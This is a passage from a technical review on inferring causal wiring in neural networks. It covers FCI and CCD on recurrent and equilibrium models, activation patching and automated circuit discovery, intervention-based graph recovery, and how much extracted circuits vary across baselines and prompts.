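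Most of the successful reconstructions rely on time lags and noisy spiking. They do not show how reliably wiring can be inferred by assuming causal faithfulness, especially when the data contain only settled states.

In *Neuro-PC*, Biswas and Shlizerman (2020) applied the PC algorithm to activity simulated with recurrent network equations. Their method gives PC several time-delayed copies of each neuron's activity, repeats the analysis on many time windows, and keeps the connections that appear in at least half of them. They tested it on six networks of four to 13 neurons, simulating each one 50 times. It improved accuracy over ordinary PC by more than 20% in all six, mainly because it added fewer false connections.

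However, Biswas and Shlizerman set the weights by hand, and none of the six networks had a loop between neurons. They also scored whether one neuron influences another, directly or through others, which is easier than finding the direct connections.

*Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019) tests several methods on synthetic brain-imaging signals from systems with feedback. One of them is an adaptation of the first correct method for linear loops. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* compares CCD and CCI on simulated graphs with loops. There appears to be no published test of CCD, FCI or any other cyclic discovery method on the units of a trained recurrent or equilibrium network.

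### A direct test

A small deep equilibrium model would be enough for such a test. It could have 12 tanh units in four rings of three, with one connection from each ring to the next, making 15 connections in total. The researcher would hold all other weights at zero during training, so the true graph would be known exactly. Dividing the units into several rings is important because FCI's output would be uninformative if all the units formed a single component.

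The network could learn a simple function of one number that enters through a single unit. If the researcher did not record this number, it would be part of that unit's own variation rather than a hidden common cause. Training should also keep the update a contraction, so that σ-separation is valid.

For each row of data, the researcher would give every unit an independent random input, hold it fixed until the network settles, and record the 12 final values. The researcher should add the same noise during training so that the network learns to work with it. Recording 100,000 rows would be easy, and FCI would need at most 67,584 different independence tests.

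Comparing FCI's output directly with the true graph would be unfair, because FCI returns false connections for this network even if σ-faithfulness holds and every test is correct. It finds all 12 connections inside the rings, but it also joins each unit that feeds the next ring to all three units there, when only one of those three connections is real. So 15 of the 21 connections it returns are real, or 71%, and more data would not improve this.

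The researcher should therefore first calculate the ideal output from the true graph and then count the places where FCI's actual output differs from the ideal output. The difference between the ideal output and the true graph is a separate measure of what independence tests cannot determine.

SHD is unsuitable for this comparison because it scores a single graph, while FCI and CCD each describe a set of graphs. For example, reversing an isolated ring of three units changes three arrows, but no independence test can distinguish the two versions. It would be better to count missing connections, extra connections and wrong marks at the ends of edges separately.

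A single score would hide whether an algorithm failed to find the connections or got their direction wrong. For example, CCD did better than CCI at the four largest of six sample sizes, but CCI did better at all of them when the researchers switched off its rules for orienting edges.

Using a version of the network with linear units would let the researcher distinguish failures of faithfulness from sampling errors. The researcher can calculate the network's covariances exactly from its weights and give them to CCD, which is designed for linear loops. Any remaining false independence must then come from influences that cancel.

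To test whether training causes such cancellation, the researcher could train 100 networks and compare each with a copy that has the same connections but randomly shuffled weights, rescaled if necessary so that the copy still settles. If causal discovery missed more connections in the trained networks than in the copies, that would suggest that training makes influences cancel. Adding a second connection between neighbouring rings would make the test more demanding, because influences along parallel paths could then cancel.

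The same runs could also show how much information a researcher loses by recording only the settled state. If the researcher records the first few steps too, a method based on time lags can analyse the same network with the same noise. If that method finds the 15 connections while FCI returns only the ambiguous graph, the missing information was in the timing.

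## Interventions as a replacement for faithfulness

Most investigators cannot set variables at will, and assuming causal faithfulness makes up for this. Researchers who study neural networks can set them. Interventions can reveal connections that recordings miss when paths cancel out, and in acyclic networks they require much weaker assumptions. Loops make interventions harder to use, and even complete access to a forward pass does not determine which small circuit explains a behaviour.

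### Activation patching

The standard intervention in interpretability research is activation patching. Suppose the prompt is "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom gave the ticket to", which a language model should complete with "Anna". Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the three runs that a researcher needs to measure one component's contribution, such as that of an attention head:

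1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt, and the researcher stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered prompt, for example one in which Anna gives the ticket, so that the right answer is "Tom".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the head's output with its value from the corrupted run. All later components compute their values from the new one.

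Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the head's score as the difference between the patched run and the clean run:

$$S = Y\big(x, M(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x, M(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted one, $M$ is the head's output, and $Y$ measures the answer, for example as the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom". If $Y$ is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the patched run, $S$ is −2. This direction of patching tests whether the answer depends on the component. Researchers also patch a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to restore the answer.

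Patching is an intervention in the sense of structural causal models, so it removes the problem of exact relations. In the earlier chain $X \to Y \to Z$, where $X$ fully determines $Y$, a researcher can patch $Y$ alone and see whether $Z$ changes.

Patching also removes the influence of hidden common causes on a component. In the earlier example, where an autoencoder missed some information, patching feature $Y$ would not change $Z$, which would show that the edge between them is false. But interventions on features are less precise than interventions on heads, because feature directions overlap and changing one reading also shifts others.

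A researcher can patch a single connection between two heads. The later head's input is a sum that includes the earlier head's output, so the researcher subtracts the earlier head's clean output from that sum and adds its corrupted output. Every other component still receives the clean output.

### Deleting edges by measured effect

Automated circuit discovery applies such patches to one edge after another. The best-known algorithm, ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023), repeatedly removes the edges whose patching least affects the model's output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the greedy procedure behind many such methods. The procedure starts with the full graph, tries to delete one element at a time, for example from the output backwards, and keeps each deletion if the remaining circuit still matches the model closely enough.

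The PC algorithm and ACDC both remove edges one by one, but PC removes an edge when the two components it connects test as independent, while ACDC removes an edge when patching it barely changes the output. ACDC therefore doesn't need causal faithfulness. Its result is narrower, because it drops any edge that strongly affects a later component but not the answer under study.

Deleting components one at a time can still mislead, as Hadad and colleagues show with a small logic circuit. Its inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output is 1 when an odd number of its six components are on. One component copies $x_2$, two copy $x_1$, two indicate whether the inputs differ, and one is always off. Each duplicated pair cancels, so the output always equals $x_2$. Greedy deletion removes the component that is always off and then stops, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. It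 keeps all five, although the one that copies $x_2$ would be enough by itself.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two heads can produce the answer, deleting one has little effect while the other remains. The algorithm therefore removes whichever head it tries first and must then keep the other, so the order of deletion determines which head appears in the circuit.

Exact patching also takes a lot of compute. According to Méloux and colleagues, it needs two runs per edge for each prompt. With 1,000 prompts and the roughly 32,000 edges among the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, it would need about 64 million runs. EAP, the gradient-based method from the earlier benchmark, gives an estimate for every edge from a few runs by multiplying the change in a component's output by the gradient of the answer measure. EAP-ig averages the gradient over several points between the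 clean and corrupted states.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-ig that moves between the two inputs has the best average performance among circuit discovery methods on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. But on the circuits with known wiring described earlier, EAP-ig was only slightly more accurate than CircuitLasso, which uses recordings alone.

### Intervention-immediacy faithfulness

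Mazaheri and colleagues prove that interventions can recover the whole causal graph under an assumption they call intervention-immediacy faithfulness. A variable's most immediate children are those it can reach only through a direct edge. The assumption is that setting a variable changes the distribution of each of these children. This must also hold when other variables are held fixed, which blocks the paths through them and can make more of the variable's children most immediate.

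In the earlier three-variable example, $X_1$ raises $X_3$ by 0.4 directly and lowers it by 0.4 through $X_2$. The procedure finds all three edges:

1. Set each variable in turn. Raising $X_1$ by 1 raises $X_2$ by 0.8 on average but leaves $X_3$ unchanged. Raising $X_2$ by 1 lowers $X_3$ by 0.5. Setting $X_3$ affects neither of the others.
2. Combine the results. $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, so a direct edge from $X_1$ to $X_3$ is also possible.
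3. Hold $X_2$ at a constant and raise $X_1$ by 1 again. $X_3$ now rises by 0.4, so the edge is real. If there were no edge, $X_3$ would stay the same.

In a linear model, the assumption only requires every edge to have a nonzero weight. With finite samples, each weight must exceed some threshold $\lambda$ in absolute value. If the weights come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the share of settings that violate this is at most $\lambda$ times the number of edges. For ten edges, this bound is 10% at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1% at $\lambda = 0.001$. Strong faithfulness failed far more often in simulations by Uhler and colleagues, although its thresholds apply to partial correlations instead of weights.

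Replacing faithfulness with interventions may require the researcher to control many variables at once. Let $\kappa$ be the largest number of variables needed to block every directed path between two variables that have no edge between them. For $n$ variables, the procedure needs on the order of $n^2$ interventions, each on up to $\kappa + 1$ variables. A researcher who can set only $k$ variables at once, with $k \le \kappa$, will be left with false edges between pairs connected by $k$ or more separate paths. For example, single interventions cannot distinguish the chain $A \to B \to C$ from the same chain with an added edge $A \to C$.

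These numbers can be large in a transformer. Suppose a head in the first of twelve layers has no edge to a head in the last, but both connect to all 120 heads in the layers between. To show that the edge is absent, the researcher must set the first head and hold all 120 heads fixed, which is easy in software. Because the order of the layers is known, the researcher can also skip the first step and make one comparison for each possible edge.

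Mazaheri and colleagues tested the procedure on 30 random acyclic graphs with ten variables and about 25 edges, using 1,000 samples per intervention. They compared it with two methods that combine interventions with independence tests. When an intervention shifted a variable by one standard deviation of the noise, all the methods did about equally well. With shifts of five standard deviations, the new procedure did better even when it could set only two variables at once. With shifts of ten standard deviations and no limit on the number of variables, it made about four errors per graph. When paths cancelled, the other methods made about 15 to 19. The comparison somewhat favours the new procedure, because it could add interventions during the search.

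Weak shifts are less of a problem in a neural network, because the researcher can run the same prompt with and without the intervention. These paired runs also help where the assumption itself fails. In the earlier XOR example, setting the input $a$ to 1 leaves the output $y$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its distribution does not change and the procedure misses the influence. But flipping $a$ flips $y$ on every prompt. The researcher can see this by comparing the two runs of each prompt, but not by averaging the signed changes across prompts, because $y$ rises on half of them and falls on the other half.

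The proofs assume an acyclic graph without hidden common causes, and interventions that fully cut a variable off from its usual causes. A forward pass meets these conditions if the researcher patches whole components and includes all of them in the graph. However, the recovered graph may be of little use, because in a densely connected network it would contain an edge for almost every pair of heads in different layers.

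### Choosing interventions that break loops

In the earlier two-unit loop, holding $x_1$ fixed stops $x_2$ from acting back on it, so the response of $x_2$ measures only the connection from $x_1$ to $x_2$. In a larger loop, the response still mixes direct and indirect effects. For example, holding unit 1 fixed in the ring $1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 1$ leaves the chain $1 \to 2 \to 3$, so unit 3 responds even though unit 1 has no direct connection to it.

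For linear loops with non-Gaussian noise, this is enough. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (Sharifian, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2025) combines interventions with independent component analysis, the method behind LiNG-D. For the two-unit loop, that analysis alone left it unclear which equation belongs to which unit. If the researcher sets $x_1$ from outside and repeats the analysis, the equation $x_1 - 0.5x_2 = e_1$ no longer appears in the result. That equation must therefore belong to unit 1. This rules out the alternative loop with weights of 2, so the researcher no longer has to assume that the loop is stable.

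Each intervention reveals one unit's direct causes and their weights. To identify the whole graph, the researcher must intervene on at least one unit in every cycle, because reversing a cycle without an intervention would give another graph that fits all the results. The smallest set that contains at least one unit from every cycle is called a minimum feedback vertex set, and its size is a lower bound on the number of interventions needed.

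The bound depends heavily on the wiring. A single ring of 50 units requires one intervention, and four separate rings require four. If ten units all feed one another, every pair forms a cycle, so the researcher has to intervene on nine of them.

A researcher who doesn't know the graph cannot compute this set in advance, so Sharifian and colleagues choose interventions one at a time. At each step, their method samples graphs that still fit the data and picks the unit where intervening should eliminate the most candidates on average. They prove that, for any fixed number of interventions, this strategy eliminates on average at least 63% as many graphs as the best possible strategy. In simulations, it needed only slightly more interventions than the lower bound, even when it had to estimate the equations from finite samples.

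Loops are harder to recover when the equations are unrestricted. Sharifian and colleagues describe earlier work by Mokhtarian and colleagues that covers this case, but it requires experiments that intervene on about as many variables at once as there are in the largest strongly connected component. In a looped transformer whose 144 heads all influence one another, the researcher would have to control nearly all of them at once.

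### Learning nonlinear loops from many experiments

Recent methods avoid such large experiments by fitting one model to data from many small ones. *SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) models a system as $x = f(x) + e$, where $f$ is a neural network with a mask that specifies which variables can influence which. Gradient descent adjusts $f$ and its mask together to maximise the likelihood of the data from all the experiments, with a penalty on edges.

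As in the earlier formula for loops, the probability density contains the determinant of $I - J(x)$. SCOUT keeps $f$ a contraction, so the following series converges:

$$\log\lvert\det(I - J)\rvert = -\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{tr}(J^m).$$

The trace of $J^m$ adds up the influence along all closed paths of $m$ steps, so every term is zero if the graph is acyclic. SCOUT estimates the sum from a random number of terms, which takes much less computation than evaluating the determinant.

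SCOUT uses soft interventions, which change a variable's noise or function but leave its incoming connections in place, and it works even when the variable changed in each experiment is unknown. Turkoglu and colleagues tested it on nonlinear loops of ten variables, with one experiment per variable and 1,000 samples in each. It recovered the graph almost perfectly when the interventions shifted or rescaled the noise. When the interventions changed a variable's function and the noise was Gaussian, SCOUT did no better than older methods. Its accuracy stayed fairly high for graphs of up to 70 variables.

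People who patch a network already know which component they changed, so they have little use for identifying unknown targets. Soft interventions may be more useful, since a small shift keeps activations close to their normal values. But the Gaussian tests used large shifts of four standard deviations of the noise.

SCOUT assumes there are no hidden common causes. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (Sethuraman and Fekri, 2025) presents a related method that drops this assumption and represents hidden causes as correlations between Gaussian noise terms. The method uses hard interventions, which do cut incoming connections. On nonlinear systems of ten variables, it did about as well as older methods when there were fewer than three interventions, and increasingly outperformed them with more. Its errors grew as the graphs grew to 80 variables, but it still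 outperformed the alternatives in many cases.

Both methods still need faithfulness, because their guarantees assume that σ-faithfulness holds, including in the data from interventions. Even then, the methods are guaranteed to recover only an equivalence class of graphs. Sethuraman and Fekri say it is an open problem which interventions would identify a single graph when a nonlinear system has both loops and hidden common causes. In their simulations, intervening once on each variable was enough.

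Both groups tested their methods on simulated systems and gene data, not on trained neural networks. The methods would suit a deep equilibrium model built as a contraction if the researcher injected independent noise into every unit, but they might not suit a looped transformer. Turkoglu and colleagues applied SCOUT to a gene simulator whose equations need not be contractions, and it still did better than the older methods but did not fully recover the graph.

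### Values the network never produces

An intervention shows how a network responds to a particular change, which may never happen in normal use. Hadad and colleagues note that setting components to zero has drawn criticism because such values may never have occurred in training. Other researchers instead substitute a component's average value or its value on another prompt.

A value patched in from another prompt is realistic by itself but may not fit with the rest of the computation. If two heads always produce the same output, patching one makes them differ, and training never determined how later layers should respond to that. The problem grows with the number of components the researcher controls, so holding 120 heads fixed to isolate one edge is easy to do but may produce a very unusual state. An edge found this way is real in that some setting reveals it, but it may have no effect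 on any actual prompt.

Hadad and colleagues propose a stricter test for circuits. As the input varies over a continuous region, the components outside the circuit can take a range of values. They call the circuit patching-robust if its output stays within a fixed distance of the full model's output for all of those values. They check this with a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs. In their experiments on vision models, extremely small perturbations could make circuits found by sampling diverge from the model.

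This test rules out values that no input in the region produces. But it still combines the excluded components' values from one input with the circuit's values from another, so the network as a whole may be in a state it would never reach without the intervention.

### Dependence on the baseline

A patching score also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m - 1)$ from a component with value $m = 2$. Replacing $m$ with 0 lowers the neuron's output by 1, and replacing it with an average of 1.5 lowers it by 0.5. On a prompt where $m$ is 0.5, replacing it with 0 or 0.8 has no effect, so the connection seems absent.

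Méloux and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must choose a later year than the one in the prompt. They created corrupted inputs by adding noise to the embeddings, and increased the noise from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amount of noise, and the overlap between them varied most when the noise was around 0.2.

Other choices also affect which circuit is found. On the same task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-ig found a circuit with 28 edges. Another version, which used a different replacement value and took the median over prompts instead of the sum, found one with 10 edges. The reported overlap of 0.086 implies that the two circuits shared only three edges. Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of the prompts, so the error rate is no basis for preferring either.

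The differing circuits may each be correct for the intervention that produced them, because a small disturbance and a large one can travel through different parts of a network. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the intervention and reporting how the circuit changes.

### Circuits that change with the sample

In the same study, Méloux and colleagues found that circuits also depend on which prompts the researcher uses. They computed exact patching scores for every edge in GPT-2 small on the name-copying task. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

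They then extracted circuits repeatedly from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks. They varied the prompts by resampling the original dataset with repetition, generating new datasets, or paraphrasing. The overlap in the table is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either:

| Source of variation | Average overlap | Average disagreement with the full model |
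|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The rows are not fully comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for the subject–verb agreement task.

Some of this variation probably arises because a model can use different components for different prompts, so an edge's effect may vary even if every measurement is exact. Some of the circuits were also poor explanations. On the name-copying task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Larger circuits that reproduce the behaviour might be more stable.

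Méloux and colleagues add that they counted all edges equally, so a stable core could exist alongside minor edges that vary. They computed exact scores for only one model and one task, and their other results come from EAP and its variants.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even exact measurements on every possible input may not determine the smallest details of a circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then checked every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each allowed 536 consistent ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates.

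They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network could be carrying them out. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways. In each case, swapping in values from other inputs had the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. All 159 explanations therefore pass this interventional test, and repeating it would not rule any of them out.

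The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to about 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Keeping only the sparsest interpretations also left more than one.

Each network still has only one set of weights and one graph of direct effects, which interventions on its neurons can recover. The ambiguity arises when a researcher looks for a small part of that graph that is enough to produce a behaviour, since several parts may each be enough. This may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control the network, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, but it matters more if someone claims to have found the mechanism.

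Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits in language models reflect different computations. Each model had to copy a token that appeared earlier in the text. They chose the tokens from four bands, based on how common they were in the training data. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they extracted three circuits per band and three for a mixed control.

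The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges that appeared only in the circuit for one band also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that did the same job, probably because a greedy algorithm has to choose between redundant connections.

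To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two rules used separate components, the tests found differences in both structure and function. On the copying task, however, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests also did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

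Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest separating stable connections from accidental ones by extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. They also recommend testing only those connections. Researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component instead, a practice that raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Much of a circuit's apparent success can therefore come from connections that the algorithm deleted.
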